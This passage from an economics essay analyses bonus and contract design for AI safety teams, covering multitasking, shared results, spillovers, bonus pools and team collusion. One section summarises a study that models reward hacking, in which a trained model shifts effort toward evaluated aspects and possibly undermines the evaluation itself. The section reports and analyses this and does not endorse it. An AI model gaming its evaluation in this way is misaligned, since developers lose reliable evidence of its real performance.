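An incident-free year is much closer to what the developer wants, but it is very weak evidence of effort. Suppose successful safety work raises the chance of an incident-free year from 90% to 95%, so f = 0.90 and d = 0.95. With C = 1 and a bonus of $500,000, the team's success probability is only 0.025, and the developer pays about $451,000 on average. To raise that probability to 0.30, as the noisy test did, the developer would have to promise $6 million and would pay almost $5.5 million on average. Such a bonus also gives people a reason not to report incidents,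 as has happened with workplace injuries.

### Who should do the unmeasured work?

One way to protect unmeasured work is to give it to a different team. Holmström and Milgrom consider two identical people who divide many small tasks. In their model, each task should belong to only one person, because sharing it would expose both to the same risk for no benefit. One person should take the tasks that are easiest to measure and the other those that are hardest to measure. The first can then have a strong bonus without neglecting hard-to-measure tasks, since the other person is responsible for them.

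A developer could pay one group bonuses for running standard tests and pay another a fixed salary to investigate unfamiliar failures. Some work can't be divided this way. For example, a reviewer who clears warnings can always save time by thinking less about each one, and a separate team can't do that thinking for them.

If the easy- and hard-to-measure work can't be separated, it matters more who does it. *The Value of Non-Value-Maximizing Managers* (Chaigneau, Edmans and Sahuguet, 2026) shows that a company with several goals may do best to appoint a manager who is biased towards the goal that is harder to measure. The company can then offer strong incentives for the other goal without causing the manager to neglect the harder-to-measure one. *Misaligned Agents* (Chaigneau, 2026) uses this idea to explain why companies committed to social and environmental goals often hire chief executives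 who care about those goals but tie little of the executives' pay to them.

A team's own stake in its work, discussed in the previous section, can reduce the loss when the developer can't measure a task. Suppose a team has two equally important tasks, neither of which affects the cost of the other, and the developer can measure only one. If the team cares only about money, half the surplus is lost. If its own stake in the unmeasured task is half of what the task is worth to the developer, only an eighth is lost. So a team that cares about the work is most useful where the developer can't measure results, and the bonus money can go to measurable work.

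### Reward hacking as the same problem

AI developers have a similar problem with the models they train. Reward hacking occurs when a model scores well in training without doing what its developer wanted. *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (Wang and Huang, 2026) applies Holmström and Milgrom's theory to reward hacking.

They assume that a model's work has several aspects, that the evaluation covers only some of them, and that the model responds to the evaluation. The model divides a fixed amount of effort among the aspects, with diminishing returns on each. Let wᵢ be the importance of aspect i to the developer and rᵢ the weight it has in the evaluation. The model behaves as if the aspect were worth

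λrᵢ + (1 − λ)wᵢ if the evaluation covers it,

(1 − λ)wᵢ if it does not.

Here λ, between 0 and 1, is how far the evaluation drives the model's behaviour, as opposed to the developer's real aims.

Their main proposition is that aspects outside the evaluation never get more effort than the developer would want, and that the total value of the work is lower than it could be. The model shifts effort until one more unit of effort has the same weighted benefit in every aspect. The aspects outside the evaluation have the lowest weights relative to their true importance, so they lose effort to the others because total effort is fixed.

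The proposition doesn't show that the loss is large. Suppose two aspects are equally important, the evaluation covers only one of them, at its true weight, and quality rises with the square root of effort. With λ = 0.5, the covered aspect gets 80% of the effort, but total quality falls by only about 5%. With λ = 0.9, it gets 99% and quality falls by 23%.

Wang and Huang also argue that hacking gets worse without limit as a model gains tools, because every pair of tools can interact in ways that need checking. If every pair does, ten tools create at least 55 aspects and twenty create at least 210. If a developer can evaluate three aspects per tool, its coverage would fall from 55% to 29%. But lower coverage doesn't always mean more distortion. In their theory, if the evaluation covered nothing, the model would divide its effort exactly as the developer wished, much like the builder on a fixed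 wage.

The result about how effort is divided also applies to people, since it comes from a theory about people. For a team, a low λ corresponds to caring about the safety work itself. But the theory fixes total effort, while people can work more or less. It therefore can't show whether a bonus is worth offering, because the main reason to offer one is to get more work.

Wang and Huang propose calculating in advance which aspects a model will neglect. For some evaluation systems, a developer can compute how the score responds to each aspect, but it will rarely know this much about how a team can influence a bonus. Wang and Huang report no experiments, and they conjecture that more capable models will start to undermine the evaluation itself. People can undermine an evaluation too, for example by writing reports that are hard to check.

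### Evidence from factories and schools

IZA World of Labor's *Multitasking at work* concludes that the problem occurs in many settings. Its severity seems to depend on whether anyone can see the neglected work.

In *Testing the Theory of Multitasking* (2015), Hong, Hossain and colleagues studied 126 workers who did simple jobs, such as packing clocks, at five factories in south-eastern China. Managers recorded each worker's output but checked at most 5% of the products for quality, without noting who had made them. After a baseline period, each worker spent one period with a bonus for hourly output above a target and another with only an encouraging letter. Half got the bonus first. Inspectors hired by the researchers secretly checked every product.

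Output was 16.2% higher with the bonus than with the letter. The average defect rate was 0.9% in the baseline period, 1.2% with the letter and 1.6% with the bonus. After allowing for differences between workers, Hong and colleagues estimate that the bonus raised the defect rate by 72% compared with the letter. That percentage is less certain than it looks, because their method uses logarithms, which are undefined at zero, and about a quarter of the hourly records had no defects.

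Workers who normally earned a flat hourly wage responded most. Their output rose by 29% and their defect rate nearly doubled. Workers already on piece rates produced only 3.7% more, with no significant change in defects. Hong and colleagues kept this conclusion in their 2018 published version. Most safety staff earn salaries, so they are closer to the flat-wage group.

Even so, output minus defects rose. At the average defect rates, and assuming each product could have only one defect, a factory that made 100 units with 1.2 defects would make about 116 with 1.9. The loss from one defect would have to equal the value of about 25 good units to cancel the gain, even before counting the bonus. That is unlikely for a clock, but a serious flaw in an AI model could easily do more harm than 25 routine checks are worth.

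The earlier studies that Hong and colleagues review mostly found a weaker trade-off or none, often where managers could see quality. In one of the same factories, Hossain and List tested bonuses on tasks whose quality was visible and found no loss of quality. When an economics journal paid its referees to report on time, they reported faster, and their advice to the editor, who knew their names, was no worse. Their reports to the authors, who didn't know their names, became slightly shorter. A developer that pays per review could therefore record who did each one and recheck some, even if it has no formula for quality.

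A large trial in India found little harm from bonuses tied to test results. *Teacher Performance Pay* (Muralidharan and Sundararaman, 2011) evaluated a programme in Andhra Pradesh that paid teachers in randomly chosen government primary schools for improving their pupils' results. After two years, their pupils scored 0.27 standard deviations higher in mathematics and 0.17 higher in language than pupils in comparison schools. They also did better on both conceptual and mechanical questions, and in subjects that carried no bonus.

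One likely reason is that children who read and calculate better also learn other subjects more easily, so teaching the measured subjects helped with the unmeasured ones. In the Chinese factories, working faster left workers less time to be careful. A bonus for a safety benchmark is more likely to resemble the Indian programme if making the model safer is the easiest way to raise the score. If it is easier to train the model on questions similar to the benchmark's, the score may rise without the model becoming safer.

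## Teams that share a result or affect one another's work

A test may also cover the work of several teams. When a model resists an attack, the credit may belong to the safety team that trained it, the product team that limited its access, or both. The developer sees only one result and has to use it to motivate every team.

Economists call this moral hazard in teams, after Bengt Holmström's 1982 article *Moral Hazard in Teams*. Moral hazard is their term for the problems that hidden effort causes.

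### One result to share

Suppose two teams work to make a model safer. If their efforts are e₁ and e₂, the improvement is worth e₁ + e₂ million dollars, and an effort of e costs a team e²/2 million dollars. The surplus, which is the value of the improvement minus both teams' costs, is largest when each team's effort is 1. The improvement is then worth $2 million, the effort costs each team $500,000, and the surplus is $1 million.

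If the teams split the value of the improvement equally, each chooses an effort of 0.5, because it bears the whole cost of extra effort but gets only half the benefit. The surplus falls to $750,000. With four such teams, each chooses 0.25, and the surplus is $875,000 out of a possible $2 million.

Dividing the shared result unequally doesn't get every team to choose the efficient effort. To choose it, a team must gain a full dollar from every extra dollar of value it creates. Two teams would need two dollars for each extra dollar of value, but there is only one to share. *Moral hazard in risk-averse teams* (Rasmusen, 1987) recounts Holmström's proof that no contract that always pays out everything the teams produce can lead to efficient effort.

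Holmström's solution is to withhold the money when the result falls short. Suppose the developer promises each team $1 million if the improvement is worth at least $2 million, and nothing otherwise. If one team chooses an effort of 1, the other nets $500,000 by also choosing 1 and loses the whole bonus if it chooses any less. It is therefore an equilibrium for both teams to choose 1, and the surplus is the full $1 million.

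When each team has its own result, unspent money is wasted, because the developer could have promised it to whichever team succeeded. When teams share a result, the developer can't tell which one fell short. Any money it pays after a shortfall also goes to the team that caused it, so a team loses less by slacking. The rule is still to pay the full budget for success and nothing for failure, but now no team is paid if one of them fails.

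This contract has other equilibria. In one, neither team works, because a team that reached the target alone would bear $2 million in effort costs to earn $1 million. In another, the teams reach the target with efforts of 1.4 and 0.6. The harder-working team bears a cost of $980,000 to earn $1 million, but it would earn nothing if it cut back.

The developer must also keep its word. If the improvement is worth $1.99 million, the teams will want to cancel the contract and share the money. Holmström suggested having someone outside the team keep the money, and here the developer can do that. But Rasmusen points out that whoever keeps the money gains from a shortfall. In this example, a developer spending ordinary money would save $2 million if the teams missed the target by $10,000, and the developer probably also runs the test. A developer with an exclusive-use budget has no such motive to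 find a shortfall.

Holmström's result also assumes that luck doesn't affect the outcome. If bad luck made the teams miss the target more than half the time despite full effort, a $1 million bonus wouldn't, on average, cover the $500,000 cost of that effort.

Rasmusen found an exception for teams that dislike risk. The developer can pay out everything and still get efficient effort if it gives the whole sum to one randomly chosen team after a shortfall, because the teams will work to avoid the lottery. If payments can't be negative, this works only if the teams dislike risk a great deal. A company would probably also struggle to defend such a lottery to its safety staff, especially when bad luck can trigger it.

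### Making sure that everyone works

A team may be willing to work only if it expects the others to. Suppose a model passes an outside review only if two teams each complete a task. Working costs a team $100,000 and guarantees that it completes its task. A team that doesn't work still has a 50% chance of completing it. The model has a 100% chance of passing if both teams work, 50% if one does and 25% if neither does. The developer sees only whether the model passes.

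If team A expects team B to work, A's own work raises the chance of a pass by 50 percentage points, so a $200,000 bonus is enough to get A to work. If A expects B to shirk, A's work adds only 25 points, and A needs $400,000. With bonuses of $200,000 each, there is one equilibrium in which both teams work and another in which both shirk.

The developer can rule out joint shirking by offering A $400,000, which is enough to make A work whether or not B does. B knows this, so $200,000 is enough for B. (Strictly, each bonus must be slightly higher, so that neither team is indifferent between working and shirking.) The total rises from $400,000 to $600,000, and A gets twice the bonus that B does, although the teams are identical and do the same work.

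Eyal Winter established this result in *Incentives and Discrimination* (2003), which also shows that tiny differences between teams can lead to large differences in pay. If B's work cost $99,000 instead of $100,000, the cheapest guarantee would give B $396,000 and A $200,000.

Whether the guarantee is worth the extra $200,000 depends on how likely the teams are to lose confidence in each other. Suppose a developer keeps whatever it doesn't spend and values a pass at $1 million. The guarantee is then worth the money only if there is more than a 44% chance that teams with equal bonuses would both shirk. If the developer values a pass at $5 million, a 6% chance is enough.

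*Rank Uncertainty in Organizations* (Halac, Lipnowski and Rappoport, 2020), which supplies the production model used here, shows that private offers make the guarantee cheaper. A team that thinks there is a 50% chance the other team will work expects its own work to add 37.5 points on average, so it needs a bonus of about $267,000.

To create these even odds, the developer gives the teams consecutive ranks, such as 4 and 5, and tells each team only its own. A team with rank 1 knows it is first and gets $400,000, so it works whatever the other team does. A team with rank 2 can then count on a team with rank 1 to work, a team with rank 3 can count on one with rank 2, and so on. If there are many possible ranks, almost every team gets a middle one and doesn't know whether the other is above or below it. Each team then gets about $267,000, for a total of about $533,000.

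The scheme is cheaper and fairer than the open one, but it fails if the teams can show each other their contracts. Halac and colleagues suggest that this may help explain why many American employers forbid staff to discuss their pay. Contractors who have never met are less likely than internal teams to compare offers.

A developer can often do better by changing what it or the teams can see. In lecture slides on the same model, Winter (2024) notes that the guarantee is cheaper if the teams act one after another. Suppose B can see, before starting, whether A has worked. With a bonus of $200,000, B works if A did but not otherwise. A's work therefore raises the chance of a pass from 25% to 100%, so A needs a bonus of only about $133,000. The developer could ask the product team to finish and document its tests before the safety team begins its review, as long as the safety team can tell careful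 tests from careless ones.

The developer might instead check one team's task directly. If it pays A $200,000 for completing its own task, A has no reason to worry about B, and B can count on A. *Monitoring Team Members* (Camboni and Porcellacchia, 2022) studies firms that have both individual and team measures. If workers trusted each other to work, the firm would keep rents lowest by using both measures for everyone. But workers paid team bonuses may doubt that their colleagues will work, so the firm typically pays some workers on individual results alone.

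| Arrangement | Team A's bonus | Team B's bonus | Total | Can both teams shirk in equilibrium? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal bonuses, known to both | $200,000 | $200,000 | $400,000 | Yes |
| Unequal bonuses, known to both | $400,000 | $200,000 | $600,000 | No |
| Private offers | $267,000 | $267,000 | $533,000 | No, if they can't compare contracts |
| B sees A's work first | $133,000 | $200,000 | $333,000 | No |
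| Developer checks A's task | $200,000 | $200,000 | $400,000 | No |

### When one team's work makes another's more useful

In the review example, when one team works, the other team's work raises the chance of a pass by twice as much. Effects like this are called spillovers. They matter even if the teams are sure to settle on the developer's preferred equilibrium, because a bonus that makes one team work harder also changes how much the others gain from their own bonuses.

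Consider a testing team and a tools team that builds software for the testers. Let their efforts be a₁ and a₂, with costs of a²/2 in millions of dollars, and let the probability of success be

a₁ + 2a₁a₂.

The tools team achieves nothing unless somebody uses its tools. Suppose the developer can promise a total of $500,000 after a success. If the testers get all of it, they choose an effort of 0.5 and the probability of success is 50%. An equal split lowers the probability to 44%. The best division gives the testers about $384,000 and the tools team about $116,000, which raises the probability to 57%.

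Dasaratha, Golub and Shah (2026), in *Incentive Design with Spillovers*, derive a condition for the best division when the developer can see only the joint result and payments can't be negative. For every team that gets a bonus,

productivity × centrality × marginal utility of money

must be the same. Productivity is how much a little more effort by the team improves the joint result if nobody else changes what they do. (It also allows for how fast the team's costs rise.) Centrality is the total improvement when the developer slightly strengthens the team's incentive and everyone adjusts. Marginal utility is how much the team values another dollar, which matters because a team that hardly notices the money won't respond to it.

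Centrality adds up a chain of reactions. In the example, one more unit of effort by the tools team makes testing more useful, so the testers add 0.77 units of their own. This makes the tools more useful, so the tools team adds another 0.18, and so on. Dasaratha and colleagues write the sum as

c = α + αM + αM² + …,

where α lists the teams' productivities and M records how strongly each team responds to each of the others. At the best division, the testers have a productivity of 1.22 and a centrality of 1.75, while the tools team has 0.93 and 2.27. Both products are about 2.1. If one were higher, the developer could improve the result by moving money to that team.

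The condition is the same whether the developer maximizes profit or minimizes the cost of reaching a given level of performance, so it also applies under a fixed budget.

Spillovers can reverse the ranking of teams by pay. In one of Dasaratha and colleagues' examples, two people are twice as productive on their own as two others, who add twice as much to their colleagues' productivity. The first pair gets about sixteen times as much pay as the second when spillovers are very weak, about the same when they are intermediate, and much less when they are strong. A payer that ignores strong spillovers can miss most of the profit it could have made.

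But a team can also lose pay by becoming better connected. Suppose team 1 already works closely with team 2, and teams 2 and 3 then find a way to help each other. In a three-person version of this case, strengthening the new link makes it worthwhile to pay the third person, partly with money that would have gone to the second. A stronger link never makes the payer worse off, but a safety team that expected to lose pay this way might avoid building tools for a third team.

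These calculations require the developer to know who helps whom, and by how much. Dasaratha and colleagues find that small errors do little harm when spillovers are moderate. Errors matter most when the workforce is split into separate groups with strong spillovers within each, because a slight mistake can make the wrong group look more responsive. A developer with a product group in one office and a research group in another could be in this position. Shifting a little money at a time and watching the results would be wiser than trusting a single estimate.

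### Which teams to include

One team's work can also make another's less useful. Suppose two teams look for the same flaws. Either team alone finds them 60% of the time, and both together find them 80% of the time. If neither works, nobody finds them. As before, work costs $100,000.

A team working alone needs a bonus of about $167,000, because its work raises the chance of success by 60 percentage points. When both teams work, each needs $500,000, because each adds only 20 points to what the other would achieve alone. Raising the chance of success from 60% to 80% therefore means promising six times as much money. A developer with less than $1 million should offer a bonus to only one team.

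Choosing the best group from many teams is a hard computing problem. Twenty teams can form more than a million groups. In *Budget-Feasible Contracts*, Feldman and colleagues study the case in which each team chooses only whether to work, and the developer sees only whether the project succeeds. If each extra team adds less than the one before, a fast method can always find a group that achieves at least a fixed fraction of the best possible result, however many teams there are.

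The method separates out "heavy" teams, which each need a bonus of more than half the value of success. Since the budget can't exceed the value of success in this model, no affordable group contains more than one heavy team. The developer can therefore compare the best heavy team working alone with a good group of lighter ones. If the lighter group is too expensive, the method breaks it into smaller groups and keeps an effective one.

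This guarantee fails if just one team has a second way of working. *One Action Too Many* proves this with a team that can choose between a good action and a bad one. The project has at least an even chance of success if the team takes the good action and almost none otherwise. The developer can afford to motivate the good action only if one particular half of the other teams is also working. With 20 other teams, there are 184,756 possible halves, and no fast method can reliably find the right one as the number of teams grows.

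When teams only choose whether to work, and each extra team adds less than the one before, a team that is willing to work stays willing if others stop, because its own work becomes more valuable. This is also why joint shirking is not a threat in the example with the same flaws. A team with several options may respond differently. It might do a thorough review when others are working and switch to a quick check when they stop. The developer therefore can't judge one team's response without knowing everyone else's.

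Fast methods exist for simpler problems. If every action adds a fixed amount to the chance of success, whatever else the teams do, the developer can get as close to the best contract as it likes. It can also guarantee a fixed fraction of the best result when the actions are "gross substitutes", a stricter form of diminishing returns. Feldman explains that in this case a greedy procedure finds a team's best response to a bonus by repeatedly adding the action with the largest net gain.

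A developer with only three teams is more likely to have trouble estimating the probabilities, since it rarely knows how often two of them would succeed without the third. The hardness result matters more to a developer choosing among dozens of contractors who can each do the job in several ways.

### Reasons to help, and reasons not to

Teams with separate results can still affect one another. Suppose team 1 discovers a flaw, and telling team 2 about it would raise team 2's chance of success by 20 percentage points. Under the equal split from the earlier two-team case, team 1 succeeds about 45% of the time. When it does, it gets $500,000 less if team 2 also succeeds. Sharing the discovery therefore costs team 1 about $45,000 on average.

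If explaining the flaw also costs team 1 $10,000 in work, the developer would have to pay it about $276,000 for each of team 2's successes to make sharing worthwhile. Under piece rates, sharing costs team 1 only the $10,000, so $50,000 per success would be enough. A Luce contract that gives one team priority protects that team from competition but gives the other team an even stronger reason to withhold its discoveries.

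Economists have long recommended joint rewards for teams that share a result or affect one another's work. Kambhampati (2024), in *Robust Performance Evaluation of Independent and Identical Agents*, credits Itoh with showing that joint rewards can encourage help and Lazear with showing that they can discourage sabotage. A team has a reason to share what it knows when its pay rises with another team's success.

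List and Shah, in *The Impact of Team Incentives on Performance in Graduate School*, tested two kinds of group reward in pilot trials with more than 250 graduate students in a mathematics class. They put the students into study groups of three or four and randomly gave some groups a "weakest link" reward, based on the lowest-performing member, and others a "best shot" reward, based on the highest. A weakest-link reward gives strong students a reason to teach weak ones. List and Shah found evidence that such rewards can affect test scores. But small pilots with students are weak evidence of how safety teams would respond to a large bonus.

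Joint rewards can also discourage teams from exposing one another's failures, which safety work needs them to do. Suppose team 1 finds out that team 2's apparent success is false. If each team gets $250,000 for every success by either of them, reporting this costs team 1 $250,000. Under the equal split, a successful team 1 would gain $500,000 by reporting it, although competition also discourages teams from sharing flaws that would help a rival. A developer that uses joint pay should have someone outside the teams check the results.

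### When the developer doesn't know what teams might do

The developer will rarely know every way in which its teams could help or obstruct each other. Dai and Toikka (2022), in *Robust Incentives for Teams*, ask which contract is safest when the developer knows only some of the teams' options. They judge each contract by its worst result across all situations consistent with what the developer knows.

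Competition does very badly by this standard. Suppose two teams compete for $1 million under the equal split, and each has a 50% chance of success. Each team can also obstruct the other without spending anything, perhaps by withholding data, and the developer hasn't thought of this. Obstruction cuts the other team's chance of success by four fifths and the obstructing team's own chance by a tenth.

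| | Other team doesn't obstruct | Other team obstructs |
|---|---|---|
| Team's average pay if it doesn't obstruct | $375,000 | $77,500 |
| Team's average pay if it obstructs | $427,500 | $85,950 |

Each team does better by obstructing, whatever the other does. If both obstruct, expected successes fall from 1 to 0.18. This is a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side's best choice leaves both worse off. Kambhampati explains that situations like this can reduce the payer's guaranteed profit to zero under any contract that makes the teams compete.

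Piece rates would prevent this sabotage, because obstruction lowers a team's own chance of success. They wouldn't prevent a shortcut that saves one team a little work and ruins the other team's work. To prevent both, Dai and Toikka's contracts make the teams' pay rise and fall together. If the teams must split everything they produce among themselves, the best contract gives each a fixed share, like equity in a company. If the payer keeps part of the output, fixed shares also give it the highest guaranteed profit. Teams can still free-ride, so that guarantee is above zero only if the work the payer knows about is productive enough.

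Kambhampati considers a developer who knows that the teams can't affect each other's results but still doesn't know all their options. One team's success then provides no evidence about another's effort, so a developer following the informativeness principle would use piece rates. Kambhampati finds that the safest contract that treats identical teams alike must still link their pay. With two teams that either succeed or fail, each team's pay must rise when the other succeeds. In the published version, *Robust performance evaluation of independent agents* (2024), Kambhampati calls this an "anti-informativeness principle".

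Suppose each of two teams can spend $250,000 on the work and be certain to succeed, and each success is worth $1 million to the developer. The developer considers a piece rate of $500,000 per success. In the worst case, the teams also have a free shortcut that succeeds slightly more than half the time, which is just often enough for them to prefer it to doing the work. The developer then earns about $250,000 per team on average.

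Now suppose the developer pays each team $500,000 only if both succeed. If one team works, the other faces the same choice as before between working and taking the shortcut. But if both take the shortcut, a team that succeeds gets its bonus only about half the time, because the other team's shortcut fails the rest of the time. The developer therefore nets about $375,000 per team.

This improvement comes entirely from the developer paying out less. The teams work no harder, so a developer with an exclusive-use budget gains nothing. Kambhampati also assumes that the teams settle on the equilibrium the developer prefers. If the shortcut succeeded only 40% of the time, piece rates would ensure that both teams worked, but the joint bonus would also allow an equilibrium in which both took the shortcut.

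These results don't contradict Goel and Hann-Caruthers's case for competitive division, which depends on the assumptions that the teams can't affect each other's results, that the developer knows the teams' options, and that unspent money is worthless to the developer. Dai and Toikka drop the first assumption, which is enough to make competition dangerous. Kambhampati retains it but lets the developer keep unspent money, so a contract that pays less in bad cases becomes attractive. A developer with a fixed bonus fund therefore mainly needs to find out whether the teams can help or harm one another.

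Aligned pay, which rewards each team for every success by either team, can produce far fewer successes under a hard cap. In the earlier two-team example, C is 2 for one team and 4 for the other, and the cap is $1 million. To stay within it, the developer can pay each team at most $250,000 per success by either team. The teams then choose success probabilities of 0.125 and 0.0625, or about 0.19 expected successes in total, compared with 0.375 under piece rates and 0.645 under the equal split. Withheld help and sabotage would have to eliminate more than 40% of the successes under the equal split before piece rates did better, and more than 70% before aligned pay did.

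## Bonus pools divided by judgement

Every contract described so far depends on a result that the developer and the teams both accept, but much safety work produces no such result. A manager who reads a report on an unfamiliar model failure can usually tell whether the investigation was thorough, but could not prove it to a court or an auditor. If the developer keeps whatever it doesn't pay out, it gains by calling good work bad. The teams know this, so the promise of a bonus gives them no reason to do good work.

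The developer can remove this temptation by using a bonus pool, where it fixes the total in advance and uses its judgement only to divide the money. An auditor can then check that the developer paid out $1 million, even if nobody can check whether the right team got it. Glover and Xue (2014), in *Relational Contracts as a Foundation for Bonus Pools*, credit this solution to Baiman and Rajan (1995) and Rajan and Reichelstein (2006, 2009).

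A pool needs at least two teams. With one team, the developer could keep its total spending fixed only by giving whatever the team wasn't awarded to someone else, such as a charity.

### The price of a fixed total

Suppose two teams each have C = 1.25, and the developer correctly rates each team's work as good or bad. The better-rated team gets the whole pool, W, and the teams split it if they tie. A good rating always raises a team's pay by W/2, from W/2 to W if the other team is rated bad and from zero to W/2 if the other team is rated good. With a pool of $1 million, each team therefore chooses a success probability of 0.5/1.25, or 0.4.

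If the ratings were verifiable, the developer could get the same effort by promising each team $500,000 for a success. That would cost $400,000 per round on average, while the pool always costs $1 million. Under the pool, the developer pays each team $500,000 even when both fail, which happens in 36% of rounds.

*Bonus Pools, Limited Liability, and Tournaments* (Budde, 2007) shows how to reduce this cost. If pay can't fall below zero and every team earns a rent as a result, the developer does better to give some of the pool to an outsider when all the teams do badly. In the example, a developer that gives the pool to charity if both teams fail needs a pool of only $625,000. A team that succeeds alone gets all of it, and if both succeed, each gets half. A successful team therefore receives $500,000 on average when the other team succeeds 40% of the time.

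Ishiguro and Yasuda (2018), in *Moral Hazard and Target Budgets*, prove that a fixed total, which they call a target budget, need not cost the developer extra. Their "irrelevance theorem" requires at least two teams that don't mind risk, results that are independent of each other, and pay that can fall below zero. Each team gets a piece-rate payment plus an equal share of the difference between the fixed total and the sum of all the piece-rate payments. In the example, each team gets $200,000 after a tie. Otherwise the winner gets $700,000 and the loser pays $300,000.

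| Scheme | Lone success: winner and loser | Both succeed, each | Both fail, each | Developer's average cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate bonuses for verifiable success | $500,000 and $0 | $500,000 | $0 | $400,000 |
| Pool that always goes to the teams | $1 million and $0 | $500,000 | $500,000 | $1 million |
| Pool that goes to charity if both fail | $625,000 and $0 | $312,500 | $0 | $625,000 |
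| Fixed total with a charge for the loser | $700,000 and −$300,000 | $200,000 | $200,000 | $400,000 |

All four schemes lead each team to choose 0.4. The ban on negative pay accounts for the whole difference between $400,000 and $1 million. A developer that can't charge the losing team $300,000 has to add $300,000 to each team's pay whatever the outcome, which turns Ishiguro and Yasuda's scheme into the ordinary pool. Budde notes that the teams could instead pay an up-front fee, if they could afford one.

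If the teams are risk-averse, the theorem holds only approximately, and only when many teams share the variation in what is left over, so it is little help to a developer with three teams.

With an exclusive-use budget, letting the money lapse has the same effect as giving it to charity. If the developer lets the $1 million lapse when both teams fail, each team's success probability rises from 0.4 to 0.57. But the developer loses nothing by paying them anyway, and a manager who wants to keep them happy may well do so. A rule against paying for failure wouldn't help, because the manager could rate both teams' work as good. If the teams expect this, their success probabilities fall back to 0.4.

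### How unequal should the shares be?

If there are more than two possible ratings, the developer has to decide how much a better rating should earn. Budde mentions Japanese firms that divide a fixed bonus in proportion to each worker's contribution. Under that rule, two teams that scored 8 and 6 out of 10 would get 57% and 43% of the pool.

Budde proves that a winner-takes-all tournament is better when the teams are identical, don't mind risk and earn a rent because pay can't be negative. Suppose the developer moves a dollar from the lower-rated team to the higher-rated one, keeping the total the same. A high rating is stronger evidence of effort than a low one, so both teams now have more to gain from working. The developer can repeat this until the lower-rated team gets nothing. The argument assumes that teams can't sabotage each other.

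A tournament can be useful even when results are verifiable. In *Bonus Pools and the Informativeness Principle*, Imhof and Kräkel compare tournaments with separate bonuses when each team's measured result is its effort plus luck. Under a hard cap of $1 million, the developer can promise each of two teams a separate bonus of $500,000 for reaching a target, or hold a tournament that pays $1 million to the team with the better result.

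If luck is normally distributed, a little extra effort raises a team's chance of winning a tournament by 29% less than it would raise its chance of reaching a well-chosen target, because the winner depends on both teams' luck. But the prize is twice as large, so the incentive is 41% stronger. In the example with only two ratings, the pool gave the same incentive as two $500,000 bonuses, so a pool seems to gain more from finer ratings than separate bonuses do.

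Imhof and Kräkel also find that a tournament can be cheaper on average if the developer withholds the prize unless one team leads by a set margin. This requires luck to have an increasing hazard rate, meaning that the larger the margin, the less likely a team that reaches it is to exceed it by much. Something must also limit how large a margin the developer can set, such as a union agreement or a shortage of money for large prizes. The margin works only with verifiable results, because a developer that judged the work itself and kept any prize it withheld could always claim that the contest had been too close.

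### A reviewer who is too kind

Developers often leave the rating to a manager who knows the teams. Managers tend to be too generous, and *Delegating performance evaluation* (Letina, Liu and Netzer, 2020) dates research on this back to the 1920s. A fixed total stops a generous manager from spending more of the developer's money. But the manager can still call every contest a tie and give each team $500,000, and then neither team has a reason to work.

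In Letina and colleagues' model, a reviewer can see how hard each team works. The reviewer cares about both the developer's profit and the teams' welfare, but nobody else knows how much weight the reviewer puts on each. The developer can't base the reviewer's pay on the ratings, because a reviewer who earned more for bad ratings would have a conflict of interest.

They prove that the developer can do no better than a contest, in which it sets the list of prizes and the reviewer decides only who gets each one. If the total depended on the reviewer's report, a reviewer who cared most about the teams would raise the total, and one who cared most about profit would lower it. If the reviewer could also choose the shares, one who cared most about the teams would make them equal whenever the teams disliked risk.

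When teams dislike risk, the best list of prizes gives one team nothing and all the others equal amounts. With three teams and $1 million, two teams get $500,000 each. If all three work, the reviewer picks the loser at random, so each team gets about $333,000 on average. A team that shirks is certain to get nothing. The developer must not reward work beyond its target, or each team would try to do slightly more than the others to avoid the draw.

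This differs from Budde's single winner because the reviewer here sees effort exactly, so one place without a bonus is enough to punish a team that shirks. When ratings are noisy, ranking first is the best evidence of effort, and a single prize gives the strongest incentive if teams don't mind the risk. With two teams, both approaches give the whole pool to one team.

Picking a loser at random lowers the developer's profit when teams dislike risk. If two teams value money by its square root and the burden of effort rises with the square of effort, the developer gets 79% of the profit it would make if it could see and enforce effort. It would get all of that profit if the teams didn't mind risk.

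General Electric made this kind of forced ranking famous in the 1980s and 1990s. Critics object that it makes managers punish someone even when the whole group is excellent. Letina and colleagues reply that managers who are free to reward everyone may do so no matter how badly people work.

They assume the reviewer has no favourites. Suppose the reviewer in our two-team example gives the pool to a favourite 30% of the time, whatever ratings the teams deserve. A good rating is then worth only $350,000 on average, and both teams' success probabilities fall to 0.28. Even the favourite makes less effort, because 30% of the time it gets the pool regardless of its work.

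### Teams that agree not to compete

Suppose the developer can see whether each of two teams has done its work but can't prove it, and the work costs each team $100,000. In a single round, a pool of $200,000 is enough to make each team willing to work if the other does, because a team that shirks alone loses its $100,000 share. But if both shirk, they tie and still get $100,000 each.

Baldenius and Glover (2010), in *Relational Contracts With and Between Agents*, study what happens when the same teams compete year after year. (They published a later version with Xue in 2016.) The teams can agree to shirk together, and if one breaks the agreement, the other can respond by competing in every later year. To prevent this, the developer must make the pool so large that winning all of it once is worth more to a team than the agreement. If the work costs H and the teams discount next year's money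 at the rate r, the pool must be at least

2H(1 + r)/r.

With H = $100,000 and r = 10%, that is $2.2 million, eleven times what a single round requires.

Giving the pool to charity when both teams shirk would end this agreement, but the teams could take turns working instead. Each would then win the whole pool every other year and do half as much work. Preventing this would also take $2.2 million, although the developer would still get half the work if it didn't prevent it.

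The developer can make such agreements harder to sustain by changing which teams compete. If there is an even chance that two teams won't meet again next year, a pool of $400,000 is enough. Baldenius and Glover recommend rotating jobs for this reason. They also find that favouring one team when both have shirked makes collusion less attractive but doesn't eliminate it.

Many companies pay out a bonus pool only if a joint result, such as profit, is good enough. Collusion is then hardest to prevent when the teams' work interacts strongly. If each team's work is of little use without the other's, a team that breaks an agreement to shirk barely improves the chance of a payout. If their work overlaps, one team can achieve most of the result alone, so the teams do better by taking turns working. Either could easily be true of a safety team and a product team protecting the same model.

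### Relying on reputation

A developer that expects to work with the same teams for years can promise each team a bonus instead of using a pool, and rely on its reputation to make the promises credible. Suppose it has two teams, each team's work is worth $150,000 a year to it, and it promises each team a yearly bonus of $100,000. Breaking both promises would save $200,000 once. But if the teams then stopped working, the developer would lose $100,000 a year in net value, which is worth $1 million today at a discount rate of 10%. It would keep its promises at any discount rate below 50%.

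A long relationship makes promises more credible but also collusion easier. Baldenius and Glover conclude that bonus pools suit short relationships and reputation suits long ones, especially when the teams' work interacts strongly.

A good objective measure, such as a reliable safety benchmark, can make the developer's promise to rate work fairly less credible. If the teams stopped trusting the developer's judgement, it could still motivate them with bonuses tied to the benchmark, so it has less to lose by breaking that promise.

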